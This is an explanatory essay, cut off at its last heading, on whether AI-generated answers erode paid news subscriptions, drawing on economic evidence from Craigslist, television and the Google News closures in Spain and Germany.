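# Generative AI and Paid News: Does AI Substitution Leave Subscription Media Intact?

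## How paid news makes its money, and what it would mean for it to stay intact

Paid news is journalism that readers pay for directly. Most of the money comes from subscriptions, and the rest from single purchases, memberships and donations. This income is called reader revenue, to distinguish it from advertising revenue. On the web, publishers usually collect it with a paywall, which blocks readers who haven't paid, either immediately or after some free articles.

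Generative AI, meaning computer systems that produce text, images or sound on request, has given people another way to learn the news. A chatbot such as ChatGPT, or a search engine such as Google, can now write an AI answer, which is text that replies to a query and draws on other people's pages. Google's version, the AI Overview, appears on its ordinary search results page. A reader satisfied with the answer may never open the article behind it, and may see less reason to subscribe to the publisher that paid for the article. Newspapers have faced new competitors before, including radio, television, free classified advertising sites, search engines and news aggregators (services such as Google News that list headlines and extracts from many publishers and link to them). These competitors variously took advertisers, visits, or the reader's reason to pay. Whether generative AI takes more from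 subscriptions than they did depends on how the paid news business works.

The New York Times, for example, now gets most of its revenue from readers. Digital-only subscriptions brought in $421.3 million of its $768.5 million revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about 55% (Katz, 2026, *New York Times Faces AI Questions as Digital Subscriber Growth Shines*). It has 13.76 million subscribers, including 540,000 who still take the printed paper (Owen, 2026, *The New York Times stays on track to reach 15 million subscribers*). The company also sells advertising, earns commissions when readers buy products it has recommended, and licenses its work to others. This reliance on readers is fairly new. Angelucci and Cagé (2017), in *Newspapers in Times of Low Advertising Revenues*, reported that advertising supplied 82% of American newspapers' revenue in 2000, and still 65% when they wrote.

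### What a newspaper sells, and to whom

A news story costs a lot to produce and very little to copy. The publisher pays for weeks of reporting, the editing and the legal check before anyone reads the story. *Newspapers and Magazines* (Chandra and Kaiser, 2016), a survey of the economics of print media, describes an industry with high fixed costs and low marginal costs, meaning that each additional copy costs little. It cites research that put the cost of the first copy at 40% to 50% of all production costs in print. A website doesn't pay for paper or delivery vans, so the first copy accounts for nearly all of its production costs.

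This makes publishers sensitive to small losses of readers. Suppose an online paper has 100,000 subscribers who each pay $100 a year, and it spends $9.5 million, almost all of it on the newsroom. It makes a profit of $500,000. If a tenth of the subscribers leave, revenue falls to $9 million, costs hardly change, and the paper loses about $500,000. Likewise, almost all the revenue from an extra subscriber is profit. A large paper can spend that money on more and better reporters, who attract more subscribers. Chandra and Kaiser count such economies of scale among the main reasons most American cities with a daily newspaper have only one.

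Newspapers also sell to both readers and advertisers, and advertisers pay more for a larger audience. Economists call this a two-sided market. If printing and delivering a year's papers to one household costs $60 and the household pays $50, the publisher loses $10 on the sale. But if advertisers pay $40 to reach that household, $30 is left over for the newsroom. This is why, in some of the theoretical models that Chandra and Kaiser review, a publisher profits by setting the cover price below the cost of the copy. If advertisers then move elsewhere and the $40 falls to $10, nothing is left for the newsroom, even though the household still subscribes.

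The effect on the subscription price is less obvious. A reader who brings in little advertising money is no longer worth subsidising, which is a reason to charge more. Angelucci and Cagé describe an opposing effect. In their model, a newspaper can attract readers by lowering its price or by hiring journalists. When advertisers pay less for each reader, a large audience is worth less, so the publisher spends less on the newsroom. With less reporting, the paper appeals less to people who wanted the journalism and did not much mind the price. The readers who stay or replace them are more sensitive to price, which pushes the subscription price down. Sales can therefore hold steady while the newsroom shrinks.

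Print readers do not necessarily dislike advertising, and some value the classified pages. More readers attract more advertisers, whose ads may then attract more readers. If either group starts to leave, the other can follow. This spiral is plausible, but Chandra and Kaiser knew of no empirical study of how it shapes newspaper markets.

Finally, publishers cannot own the facts they uncover. In the leading American case, *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co.* (1991), a dispute over copied telephone listings, the U.S. Supreme Court held that copyright never covers facts, including the "news of the day". Copyright does cover original expression, such as the wording of an article or an original selection and arrangement of facts. If a reporter spends three months establishing that a mayor took bribes, copyright can therefore protect the wording of the story but not the fact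 that the mayor took bribes.

Copyright protection is also limited for the small pieces of text that circulate online. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Study Finds Protections for News Publishers are Adequate* (2022) lists headlines that can be worded in only a few ways, very short phrases, and the snippets in searchable indexes, which courts have treated as fair use (an exception in American law that allows some copying without permission). The study it covers, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Study on Ancillary Copyright Protections for Publishers* (2022), accepted that the funding of journalism may be at risk, but concluded that the problem did not appear to be specific to copyright and recommended no new right for publishers.

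Rival newspapers have always been free to retell each other's scoops in their own words, but doing so takes staff time. A chatbot can do it very cheaply and tailor the result to each person's question. Whether it is legal to copy articles to build and run such a system is a separate question, because it concerns the articles' wording rather than the facts they report.

### Creative destruction

Creative destruction is the usual name for growth in which new products and firms displace old ones. The economist Joseph Schumpeter (1950), in *Creative Destruction*, a chapter of his book *Capitalism, Socialism, and Democracy*, described capitalism as a process that keeps remaking its own structure, "incessantly destroying the old one, incessantly creating a new one". He argued that competition from new commodities and technologies mattered more than ordinary price competition, because it threatened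 the existence of established firms and not just their profits. Department stores and mail-order houses, for example, endangered the neighbourhood shop far more than a second shop of the same type did. He also insisted on judging the process over decades, because its effects take that long to show.

Schumpeter wrote that newcomers of this kind almost always improve the quantity or quality of total output. In his examples, the new firm mostly does the old firm's job. The railway, for instance, carried the mail coach's passengers without needing the mail coach. But an AI answer about last night's council meeting depends on somebody having attended it. If the newspaper that sent the reporter closes, the chatbot company loses a source without taking over the reporting.

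The theory therefore predicts that other firms will replace the old ones, but it does not guarantee that anyone will carry on their work. Schumpeter accepted that the process could be wasteful, since many firms may fail that could have remained useful had they survived one particular crisis. He saw no point in preserving obsolescent industries indefinitely, but he did see a point in making their decline orderly. Well before chatbots, Chandra and Kaiser thought it remained to be seen whether the electronic press could replace daily newspapers as a source of factual coverage.

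### Visits gained and visits lost

A service that stands between readers and publishers can do two opposite things to a publisher's traffic. Economists worked them out for aggregators, and VoxEU's *News aggregators and the reform of the copyright legislation in Europe*, a column about the closure of Google News in Spain, sets them out. The market-expansion effect consists of the visits a publisher gains because the new service leads people to its work. The substitution effect consists of the visits it loses because people are satisfied by the new service instead. The same terms apply to sales. For visits, the balance is a subtraction:

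change in visits = visits the new service sends − visits the new service satisfies itself

Only extra visits belong in the first term. When a loyal reader who used to type in the paper's address starts arriving through a link, a direct visit (one without an intermediary) becomes a referral (one that reaches the publisher through another service), but the total number of visits stays the same. The table below uses an invented newspaper that had 1,000 visits a day, all direct, before a new service appeared.

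| | With an aggregator | With AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Extra visits the service sends | 200 | 50 |
| Visits the service satisfies itself | 120 | 300 |
| Old direct visits that now come through a link | 150 | 30 |
| Direct visits afterwards | 730 | 670 |
| Referrals afterwards | 350 | 80 |
| Total visits afterwards | 1,080 | 750 |
| Change in visits | +80 | −250 |

In the aggregator's column, the publisher gains 80 visits overall, because 350 referrals outweigh 270 lost direct visits. The publisher can cite the loss and the aggregator the referrals, and both figures are correct, but neither is the net effect. The formula doesn't assume that aggregators help publishers or that AI answers harm them. An aggregator with long extracts could replace 300 visits to the publisher and send only 50, and a chatbot with prominent links could do the reverse.

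The same service can also help one publisher and hurt another. A little-known regional paper has few direct visits to lose and many new readers to gain, while a famous national title may be in the opposite position. In each case, the effect has to be measured against what would have happened without the new service. For example, many of the visits that an AI Overview might replace used to come from Google's ordinary links, so losing them would reduce referrals and leave direct visits unchanged.

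The formula counts visits, but some visits are worth more than others. According to VoxEU, people who come through an aggregator's link skip the front page and its ads. How many lost visits add up to one lost subscription depends, among other things, on the conversion rate, which is the share of visits that end in a new paid subscription.

### How a new technology reaches subscriptions

A new technology can affect subscriptions through six channels: advertising money, visits, the flow of new subscribers, the reason to pay, payment for use, and the cost and supply of content. Losing advertising money can hurt subscriptions even if what readers want stays the same. If advertisers find a cheaper way to reach the same people, the newsroom shrinks and subscribers get less for their money.

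A fall in visits first hurts advertising, because fewer people see the pages. It can then reduce the number of new subscribers, because many publishers reach new readers mainly through search results and links, and people are unlikely to subscribe to a newspaper they have never come across. Existing subscribers may not notice any change, but some of them cancel in every period (the share who do is called churn). With fewer new subscribers to replace them, the total declines slowly, so a publisher could lose much of its search traffic and still report steady subscription figures for some time.

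AI could also weaken the reason to pay among people who already know the publisher and may already subscribe. If a chatbot tells them enough of what they used to get from the paper, they may cancel, regardless of what happens to referrals. Conversely, a paper whose search traffic collapses may keep nearly all its subscribers if they pay for something an AI answer does not supply.

Licensing, in which an AI company or platform pays for permission to use a publisher's work, could support a newsroom even as it loses readers. However, this is not reader revenue, and a publisher that depends on it has AI companies and platforms as its customers instead of readers.

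It is hard to tell whether generative AI's effect on the cost and supply of content will help or hurt paid news. AI can lower a publisher's production costs, but it does the same for everyone else, so the publisher may have to compete with much more cheap text. If original work earns less, publishers have less reason to pay for it.

Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, take several of these channels to an extreme by imagining that large language models, the programs behind chatbots, have completely replaced search engines and people no longer visit web pages. Donations, advertising income and paywall income could then disappear, publishers could lower the quality of new work or stop producing it, and the models would run short of the material they rely on. Sadeddine and colleagues argue that publishers tolerated search engines because indexing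 brought traffic, and they see no comparable exchange with language model providers outside a limited number of licensing deals. The scenario is an extrapolation that depends heavily on the replacement being complete. It also assumes that payment does not arrive in time, though Sadeddine and colleagues name payment as a way to reduce the risk.

### Four tests of "intact"

The claim that subscription media will stay intact can mean at least four things: that total reader revenue does not fall, that as many people pay for news as before, that as many publishers can cover their costs with what readers pay, or that the amount of original reporting does not fall. A market can meet some of these conditions without meeting all of them.

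A hypothetical country has ten newspapers. Each has 100,000 subscribers paying $100 a year, spends $8 million a year and employs 50 reporters. Nobody subscribes to more than one paper, so a million people pay a total of $100 million a year, and the papers employ 500 reporters in all. Some years later, one paper has grown to 600,000 subscribers, charges $120 and takes in $72 million a year. The other nine each have 40,000 subscribers, still charge $100 and take in $4 million.

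Total reader revenue is now $108 million, 8% more than the first test requires. The number of people who pay has slipped to 960,000, but total revenue doesn't show the loss because the large paper charges more. The market does much worse on the third test, because nine of the ten publishers no longer cover the $8 million each used to spend. First-copy costs are high, and a paper with 40% of its former readers must still pay the full cost of producing each story.

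The result of the fourth test depends on what the nine do next. If they close, and the large paper has expanded to 200 reporters, the country has lost 300 of its 500. If each of them instead cuts its newsroom to 20 reporters and survives, the country still has ten publishers that live on payment, but only 380 reporters. The number of publishers has held up because the nine cut their reporting. This is close to the mechanism in Angelucci and Cagé, where a newspaper responds to lower income by shrinking its newsroom and may still sell as many copies. A headcount also doesn't show where reporters work, and 200 reporters in the capital do not cover nine regional courts.

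The tests can also diverge in the other direction. Reader revenue may fall without a decline in reporting if licensing fees make up the loss or cheaper production frees money for reporting. The number of subscriptions may rise while the number of people who pay stays the same, because one person can hold several.

The New York Times added 420,000 digital subscribers in the third quarter of 2026, as both Katz and Owen reported. That is good evidence about one large publisher's reader revenue, but it cannot show whether those subscribers were new to paying for news or had cancelled another paper, or how many other publishers could still pay their reporters. Traffic studies are even less direct evidence, because none of the four tests is based on visits. A measured fall in clicks is relevant to the tests only when combined with an estimate of how many of the lost visitors would have paid.

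## Losing advertisers: what television and Craigslist did to newspapers and their readers

A new technology can take subscribers from a newspaper without carrying any news. Craigslist, a website for classified advertisements such as job, housing and used-car listings, opened in San Francisco in 1995 and has never published journalism. Advertisers moved to it because most listings were free. Newspapers lost the income and cut staff, the remaining staff covered less, and some people who wanted that coverage stopped reading. Economists have measured most of these steps, both for Craigslist and for the arrival of television. Their evidence is mainly on staff, copies sold and subscription prices, with little on visits to newspapers' websites.

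In 2000 American newspapers earned $49 billion from advertising and $11 billion from readers, according to *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers* (Djourelova, Durante and Martin, 2021). Classified ads supplied 40% of the advertising money, or almost $20 billion, which was about a third of what newspapers earned from advertisers and readers together.

### Craigslist arrives one county at a time

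Craigslist opened in different places at different times. It served only the San Francisco area until 2000, then opened sites in large cities such as Boston and Chicago, and had reached 115 places by 2005 and 331 by 2008. This made it a natural experiment, meaning an event outside the researchers' control that affects some places and not others, so they can estimate its effect. Simply comparing newspapers before and after Craigslist would prove little, because broadband spread in the same years and changed how people read the news.

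The method works only if Craigslist did not choose places where newspapers were already failing. Craigslist came earlier to counties with more people and better internet access, but once Djourelova and colleagues allowed for those two factors, the date of its arrival was unrelated to local papers' circulation or staff. Craigslist was also less likely to target such places because it made little effort to maximise profit. eBay, which owned a stake, sued Craigslist's founder over this.

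The economists used yearbooks covering more than 1,500 daily papers from 1995 to 2010, and left out the three with national circulation. They also needed to know which papers had the most to lose. As a stand-in they used whether a paper employed a manager for classified advertising before Craigslist came. In a sample of 262 papers, those with such a manager gave about 35% more pages to classifieds than similar papers without one. Leaving out the controls, the comparison is:

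change after Craigslist arrives = β + γ × (1 if the paper had a classified manager, 0 if not)

Here β is the change at papers that relied little on classifieds, and γ is the additional change at papers that relied on them heavily. For the number of jobs, β was close to zero and γ was about −3. The average paper listed 21 jobs, so the more dependent papers lost about 14% of theirs compared with the others. If broadband alone had caused the cuts, both kinds of paper should have lost jobs.

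### From a smaller newsroom to fewer readers

Craigslist led newspapers to employ fewer people, but it did not measurably reduce the number of daily newspapers in a county or the number of pages in an average issue. Papers with a classified manager cut advertising managers most, by 23%, but they also cut editors and news executives by about 9%. There were fewer editors responsible for politics and local affairs, while the number of sports and entertainment editors did not change significantly.

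Political coverage declined as well. In their 2021 draft, Djourelova and colleagues searched the archives of more than 800 papers for the names of local members of Congress and candidates, and found that papers dependent on classifieds ran about 30% fewer articles mentioning them. Mentions of national party leaders held steady. The researchers suggest that a paper can buy national stories from a news agency, but its own reporters have to cover the local representative.

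The size of this effect is uncertain. The economists later revised the study, and their newer estimate is the better one to use. *The Surprising Link Between Craigslist, Classified Ads, and Political Polarization* (Butts, 2025) reports that mentions of candidates in local congressional races fell by an average of 12%, with similar declines for local, state and national politicians. The revised study still finds a decline, but it is much smaller and now extends to national politics.

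Papers that relied on classifieds then lost readers. In the 2021 draft, their circulation per head fell by about 4% relative to the other papers. Two large surveys covering both print and online reading showed declines of 3% to 6%, so people had not simply switched to the same paper's website.

Some of the readers who left might have bought the paper for the classifieds, which 34% of readers said they read. To test this, the economists used surveys from 1999 to 2001 to identify the kinds of people who read the general news pages and the kinds who read the classifieds, then followed people of each kind in later surveys. Readership fell among those likely to read the news. People likely to read the classifieds were no more likely to leave than others. Gregory Martin, one of the economists, told Butts that most readers "weren't subscribing in order to look for used cars". The published version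 of the study, *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers* (2025), also reports the largest decline among readers with high political interest.

These readers do not seem to have replaced the paper with something else. Djourelova and colleagues found no significant increase in the use of national papers, radio, television or online news, and browsing records showed no significant change in visits to 100 news sites. The browsing records are the only part of the study that concerns visits, and they do not show whether anyone bought an online subscription. The study's estimates cannot rule out small shifts.

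Judged by the four tests of whether paid news stays intact, Craigslist reduced the amount of reporting but left the number of daily papers about the same. It also harmed some people who had never paid for a newspaper. Voters in the affected areas became less likely to split their votes between parties, which Djourelova and colleagues attribute to having less information about local candidates.

### Did readers leave over the price or the journalism?

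Robert Seamans and Feng Zhu studied the same event and also found that papers lost readers, but they explain the loss differently. Their *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets* estimates that classified advertisers saved $5.0 billion between 2000 and 2007. NYU Stern's *New Research Looks at Craigslist’s Damaging Blow to Local Newspapers* gives their estimates for papers with a classified manager: classified ad prices fell by 20.7%, subscription prices rose by 3.3%, and circulation fell by 4.4%. The price of display advertising, the larger ads printed beside articles, fell by 3.1%.

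An earlier draft by Seamans and Zhu (2011), *Technology Shocks in Multi-Sided Markets*, contains a small model that links these changes. In it, advertising money holds down the subscription price, and the most profitable price is:

p = (4 − m − n) / 8

In this formula, m is the number of potential classified advertisers, n is the number of potential display advertisers, and p is the price, on a scale where no reader would pay more than 1. The share of people who subscribe is 1 − p. If m and n are both 1, the price is 0.25 and 75% of people subscribe. If Craigslist then takes half the classified advertisers, m falls to 0.5, the price rises to about 0.31, and 69% subscribe. Craigslist doesn't affect display advertisers directly, but they now reach 8% fewer people and pay 8% less.

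The quality of the journalism never changes in this model, so readers leave only because the newspaper costs more. Djourelova and colleagues found no significant rise in subscription prices and conclude that readers left because the newspaper had become worse. They note that their data cover more years and more newspapers than Seamans and Zhu's. They also grouped newspapers by whether they had a classified-ads manager before Craigslist arrived, while Seamans and Zhu used current staff. A newspaper that dismissed its classified-ads manager because of Craigslist would change groups in Seamans and Zhu's data, which could distort the comparison.

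The two teams also measured content differently. In their draft, Seamans and Zhu compared the mix of editors (the share working on sports, business, local news and so on) and found no change. A newspaper that cuts every desk by a tenth keeps the same mix, so this test can miss a general decline. In the published version, they report that affected newspapers became more different from one another and less likely to put their content online. Djourelova and colleagues counted staff positions and searched the text of articles, so their evidence about quality is stronger. Both explanations could still be true, since a newspaper can charge more while offering less.

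The disagreement affects the estimated loss of reader revenue. With Seamans and Zhu's estimates, the higher price almost makes up for the lost copies, and reader revenue falls by only about 1%. If circulation falls by 4% and the price doesn't change, reader revenue also falls by 4%. Either loss is small compared with the one-fifth drop in the price of a classified ad.

### Television in France and the United States

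French television carried no commercial advertising until 1968, after the government changed its policy in 1967. Angelucci and Cagé used the change to isolate the effect on newspapers of losing advertising money. The channel that carried the advertisements sold only about two minutes a day, according to Columbia Business School, and its programmes did not noticeably improve in those years, so readers had no new reason to prefer television to a newspaper. Advertisers, however, could now promote their brands on television. This hurt national papers more than local ones, which relied on classified notices and nearby businesses, so the economists could use local papers as the comparison group.

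Relative to local papers, the national papers lost 24% of their advertising revenue and employed 21% fewer journalists. The space they gave to news stayed the same, as it later did in America. Their subscription price fell by 11%, while the newsstand price did not change. Total sales held steady, and a larger share of copies went to subscribers.

Although sales held steady, each subscription brought in less money, so income from readers could still fall. Angelucci and Cagé also point out that a subscriber's copy counts as sold every day, even if nobody opens it, so the number of people reading the papers may have dropped. In a smaller sample, they found signs that readers had become less educated and less affluent. The American readers who left after Craigslist arrived were disproportionately people who wanted the news.

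Television affected American newspapers differently because it competed for readers as well as advertisers. *Media Competition and News Diets* (Angelucci, Cagé and Sinkinson, 2020) covers 1944 to 1964. Television normally came first to large and wealthy cities, which would make it misleading to compare cities with and without it. But the federal regulator stopped issuing licences in 1948, mainly because of engineering problems, and did not resume until 1952. Largely by chance, many medium-sized cities got television before the freeze and similar ones only after it, so these cities can be compared.

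Where television arrived, newspaper circulation fell by 3.1%, subscription prices by 3.3% and advertising rates by 2%. Evening papers, which competed most directly with television, suffered most. In a sample of 102 papers, the number of original local stories fell by 10.1%, while national stories from news agencies hardly declined, even though early television carried mostly national news. Angelucci and colleagues explain this by the fact that readers paid one price for national news, local news, sport and weather together. Once television offered national news for free, the package was worth less to readers, and the paper had less to gain from spending money on any part of it.

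| Study | Advertising | Newsroom or content | Subscription price | Copies sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Djourelova and colleagues, Craigslist | Not estimated | Jobs −14% | No significant change | −4% |
| Seamans and Zhu, Craigslist | Classified rates −20.7%, display rates −3.1% | Papers differ more from one another | +3.3% | −4.4% |
| Angelucci and Cagé, French television advertising | Revenue −24% | Journalists −21% | −11% | No change |
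| Angelucci and colleagues, American television | Rates −2% | Original local stories −10.1% | −3.3% | −3.1% |

Losing advertisers has no consistent effect on subscription prices, which rose in one study, fell in two and did not clearly change in a fourth. But the economists who counted jobs, journalists or local stories all found fewer of them.

Craigslist alone explains only a small part of the decline in American newspapers' circulation and local political coverage. Weekday circulation, including weeklies, fell by 45% between 2004 and 2019, according to US News Deserts' *Vanishing readers and journalists*. In a study of 121 papers by Danny Hayes and Jennifer Lawless, summarised in Rebuild Local News' *Research on Local News*, local political coverage fell by 56% between 1999 and 2017. The method used to estimate Craigslist's effect leaves out anything that hit all newspapers alike, such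 as advertisers' move to Google and Facebook. The estimates are therefore good evidence of how losing advertising leads to losing readers, but they don't measure the total damage the internet did.

### From advertisers to readers

Advertising revenue at American newspapers fell from $49 billion in 2000 to $26 billion in 2010, and Columbia Business School puts it at $20 billion in 2019. The share of newspapers' revenue that came from readers rose from 18% in 2000 to about 35% in 2017, according to Angelucci and Cagé.

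Readers did not pay more in total, however, because total revenue halved over the same period. If it fell from $60 billion to $30 billion, reader revenue fell from about $11 billion to about $10.5 billion. Across the industry, then, readers' share of revenue at first grew mostly because advertising shrank. A publisher that says readers now provide half its income may have gained subscribers, lost advertisers, or both.

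The New York Times has gained subscribers, and digital subscriptions alone now bring in more than half its revenue. Few of the local papers that Craigslist hurt could have done the same. These papers had cut political and local reporting, and the readers most interested in it were the most likely to pay for a digital subscription later.

A publisher that gets most of its income from subscriptions also has a stronger reason to protect its newsroom when advertisers leave. Cutting reporters puts that income at risk, so a fall in advertising should lead to smaller cuts. This is an inference from the economics, because the Craigslist and television studies all concern newspapers that depended heavily on advertisers.

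### What carries over to AI

These effects were measured for earlier technologies. Generative AI's effect on publishers' advertising income is expected but not yet measured. Publishers may have fewer pages to show advertisements on, and AI companies may sell advertising of their own.

A website's advertising income is roughly its number of page views multiplied by what advertisers pay for each view. If AI answers reduce clicks from search engines, the publisher has fewer views to sell. For example, if search brings in 40% of a publisher's page views and AI answers remove 30% of those, the publisher loses 12% of its page views. Its advertising income also falls by 12% if advertising prices stay the same.

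How much a publisher loses depends on how much it relies on advertising. A publisher with revenue of $10 million, 80% of it from advertising, would lose $960,000, or almost a tenth of its budget. If only 25% came from advertising, it would lose $300,000, or 3%. Most of a newspaper's costs are fixed, so the publisher that relies more on advertising would probably have to cut reporters, and the later effects seen after Craigslist could follow. The publisher that relies less on it might absorb the loss. AI should therefore do less harm, through lost advertising, to a publisher that already relies on subscriptions than Craigslist did to papers that relied on classifieds.

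Advertising inside chatbots would work more like advertising on French television, as a new place for advertisers to spend the same budgets. Even a small amount could harm newspapers. In France, two minutes of television advertising a day were enough to take about a quarter of national papers' advertising revenue. Chatbots could also compete for a kind of advertising that Craigslist made valuable online. Someone who asks a chatbot which pushchair to buy or where to rent a flat reveals what they want, much as people do when they open the classified pages. Publishers that earn commissions by recommending products would face the same competition.

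There are two reasons to expect newspapers to lose less advertising to chatbots than they lost to earlier competitors. They have less left to lose, because most of the classified money went years ago. And the advertising money spent on chatbots may come mainly from search engines, which also show ads to people who have just typed in what they want. How much would come from publishers is unknown. Craigslist is a poor guide because it charged almost nothing, so much of the classified money stayed with the people who placed the notices. A chatbot company that charges for advertising would collect that money, and advertisers would switch only if they got better results or a lower price.

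Unlike Craigslist, an AI chatbot can also answer some of readers' questions about the news while it competes for a newspaper's advertisers. Craigslist offered no news, so readers had little reason to leave until the paper declined. American television is therefore the closer precedent. It took readers and advertisers at the same time, and newspapers responded by cutting even the local news that television did not offer.

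Losing advertising to AI would probably reduce subscriptions slowly, if at all. After Craigslist arrived in a county, newspapers' losses of jobs and circulation kept growing over the next four years. Martin told Butts that readers needed time to notice the paper getting thinner. If AI began to take a publisher's advertising in 2026, many of the resulting cancellations might not come until the end of the decade.

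## News aggregators and search: did links take readers or bring them?

Craigslist took newspapers' advertisers without publishing any news, whereas Google News, which opened in 2002, showed readers the newspapers' own headlines and linked to the articles. Publishers said it took their readers, while Google said it sent them new ones. Economists could test these claims because links to news disappeared suddenly in Spain, Germany and the United States, and later in Canada. Their studies measure visits, page views and some advertising income, but not subscriptions.

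### Where a reader can stop

Some readers learn enough from an aggregator's headline and extract, usually a sentence or two, and leave without visiting the publisher. Others open the article and then go back to the aggregator, so the publisher gets a page view for the article but none for its front page. A few stay on the publisher's site and read more.

Publishers stressed that many readers never click through to the articles. *Google News Shutdown in Spain Was Not as Bad*, an article by the News Media Alliance, an American publishers' association, cites a European Commission survey in which 47% of the Europeans who got news through aggregators, social media or search engines did not click through. But someone who skims headlines on Google News might not have opened a newspaper otherwise, so the survey does not show how many visits publishers lost.

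In 2009, Google claimed that Google News sent publishers a billion clicks a month, a figure that Chiou and Tucker (2017) repeat with some caution in *Content Aggregation by Platforms*. Some of those readers would have gone to the newspaper anyway, so the figure overstates how many Google News brought.

Calzada and Gil (2016) write in *What Do News Aggregators Do?* that publishers could already remove themselves from Google News, but most wanted to be listed and paid. Belgian publishers sued Google in 2006 and won, but they asked Google to list them again soon after an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2011. In a white paper, the News Media Alliance (2020) accepted that Google sends publishers "substantial traffic" but objected that it did not pay them fairly. By then the argument was largely about money, and several countries passed laws to make platforms pay for links.

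### Spain loses Google News

Spain's law required aggregators to pay for links that included extracts, and publishers could not waive the fee. Google said the fee would make Google News unprofitable because the service carried no advertising, and it closed the Spanish edition on 16 December 2014. People could still reach newspapers through ordinary search.

In *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021) studied the browsing records of individual Microsoft product users in Spain who had agreed to share their data for research. They matched each of 2,317 Google News users with a similar person who did not use the service.

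The economists paired people who had used Google News with people who hadn't, matching them by the amount and kinds of news they read from 7 January 2015 onwards, when neither had Google News. Matching them by what they read before the closure could have paired someone with little interest in news who used Google News with a keen reader who didn't. People who read alike without Google News probably had similar tastes, so any difference in their reading before the closure could be put down to Google News.

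Before the closure, the Google News users viewed about 20% more news pages than their counterparts, counting the Google News home page. On publishers' sites alone, they viewed about 10% more pages, so the closure reduced these readers' page views there by roughly a tenth. The gap in reading time on publishers' sites was larger, at 17%, which suggests that Google News users did more than glance at articles and leave.

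This method assumes that Google News left readers with no lasting habits. If people had discovered a paper through it and kept visiting afterwards, the comparison would understate how much Google News had helped publishers. Athey and colleagues left out the first three weeks after the closure for this reason, and saw no sign that the two groups diverged later. Pairing people by their earlier reading gave broadly similar results.

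Joan Calzada and Ricard Gil compared countries instead of readers. They took daily visits to Spanish news sites and used sites in countries that still had Google News to estimate what would have happened without the closure:

effect of the closure = change in visits in Spain − change in visits in the comparison country

If visits fell by 4% in Spain and rose by 6% in Italy, for example, the estimated effect would be a fall of about 10%. The published version of *What Do News Aggregators Do?* estimates the fall at between 8% and 14%. The two economists add on VoxEU that the effect grew over the first six weeks.

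News events in the comparison country can distort the result. In January 2015, the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo in Paris sent many more people to French news sites. Compared with those sites, Spanish sites would have seemed to lose visits even if nothing had changed in Spain. Calzada and Gil accounted for the attack separately in their draft.

The two studies measured different groups of readers, although their results look alike and each team cites the other's work as support. The 10% applies only to people who had used Google News, while the 8% to 14% applies to all visitors to the news sites. If Google News users accounted for 30% of a news site's page views and viewed 10% fewer pages, the site would lose only 3% of its page views overall.

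Part of the gap may come from the difference between visits and page views. A person who arrives from Google News to read one article makes one visit and views one page, while a regular reader may view ten pages in a visit. Losing Google News would therefore reduce visits by a larger percentage than page views. Other aggregators also withdrew from Spain after the law, and a comparison between countries includes the effects of anything else that changed there that winter. The evidence that publishers lost traffic is strong, but the loss across the whole Spanish press could be well below 10%. Both studies cover only desktop computers.

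### Small papers lost most

Athey and colleagues separated the 20 largest publishers from the rest. The table shows how many more or fewer pages people viewed when they had Google News.

| Pages viewed with Google News | All publishers | 20 largest | Smaller publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pages | +10% | No clear change | +26% |
| Articles | +29% | +20% | +45% |
| Front pages | −9% | −14% | No clear change |
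| Pages reached directly | −17% | −22% | No clear change |

Smaller publishers gained a great deal from Google News because it showed their articles to people who would not have thought of visiting their sites. The largest publishers gained article views but lost about as many front-page views. This pattern fits Calzada and Gil's findings, reported on VoxEU, that regional and sports sites lost the most from the closure of Google News, while national papers lost little and business papers nothing.

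The last row of the table is evidence of the substitution that publishers feared. With Google News available, people went directly to large papers less often, but they came back through links, so those papers' total page views did not fall. Calzada and Gil report the opposite in their draft, where direct visits fell by 14% after the closure. They suggest that seeing a paper on Google News reminds people to visit it later. Athey and colleagues have better evidence on this point because they could see how each reader reached a page. Calzada and Gil had only monthly shares for each source of traffic, which they multiplied by daily visits.

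After the closure, people found only some of their usual news elsewhere. They read less breaking news, less hard news (anything except sport and celebrities), and less about subjects their favourite papers covered poorly, such as sport for regular readers of a business daily. Reading fell by almost 70% for breaking news on poorly covered subjects, but by less than 20% for older stories on well-covered ones.

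Google News also led people to compare more sources. Athey and colleagues measured this with an index that equals 1 when a person reads everything on a subject at one outlet and 0.5 when the reading is split evenly between two. For articles on Catalan independence, the average was 0.80 when people went directly to news sites and 0.53 when they came through Google News.

It is less clear whether these extra visits supported more reporting. That depends on whether the small outlets did their own reporting or mostly rewrote other papers' stories, and Athey and colleagues could not tell which was more common. Calzada and Gil cite research that found about half of what 84 French news outlets published online in 2013 was copied and pasted.

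### Shorter extracts in Germany

German publishers also had a new right to charge aggregators, though not for very short extracts. Google responded by asking publishers to let it use longer ones for free. More than 200 publishers refused, including Axel Springer, which owns *Bild* and *Die Welt*. From 23 October 2014, Google showed less text and no pictures with its links to their articles. Axel Springer gave in after two weeks.

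Calzada and Gil found no significant change in visits across the publishers that had refused, but visits to Axel Springer's sites fell by 8%. The company's chief executive said at the time that its traffic from Google News had fallen by almost 80%. Both figures can be right because only some of the visits to Axel Springer's sites came from Google News.

The Axel Springer result does not show what would happen if every publisher withdrew. Axel Springer's rivals still had longer extracts and pictures on Google News, so some readers probably clicked on their stories instead. A publisher may need to stay on an aggregator because its competitors are there, even if publishers would lose little if they all left.

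The German aggregators GMX, Web.de and T-Online went further than Google and removed the same group of publishers altogether in August 2014. *Competing for Attention on Information Platforms* (Meyer, Kerkhof and colleagues, 2022) compared 57 local news sites that belonged to the group with 83 that did not, using audited visit counts. On average, removal made no difference to visits, but larger sites lost visits and roughly the smallest 45% of the removed sites gained slightly.

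Meyer and colleagues attribute this to competition for attention. On an aggregator, a small newspaper's regular readers also see headlines from better-known newspapers, and some click on those. Once the small newspaper leaves the aggregator, it may keep more of its own readers.

This seems to contradict the Spanish finding that small publishers gained most from Google News. But the Spanish closure removed everyone's links at once, while the German aggregators kept listing competitors. The studies also differ in which publishers count as small. All 140 German sites were local, so even the larger ones might have counted as small beside Spain's national papers. So it is safer to say that aggregators helped little-known papers in Spain than that they help small papers everywhere.

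### When the Associated Press vanished from Google News

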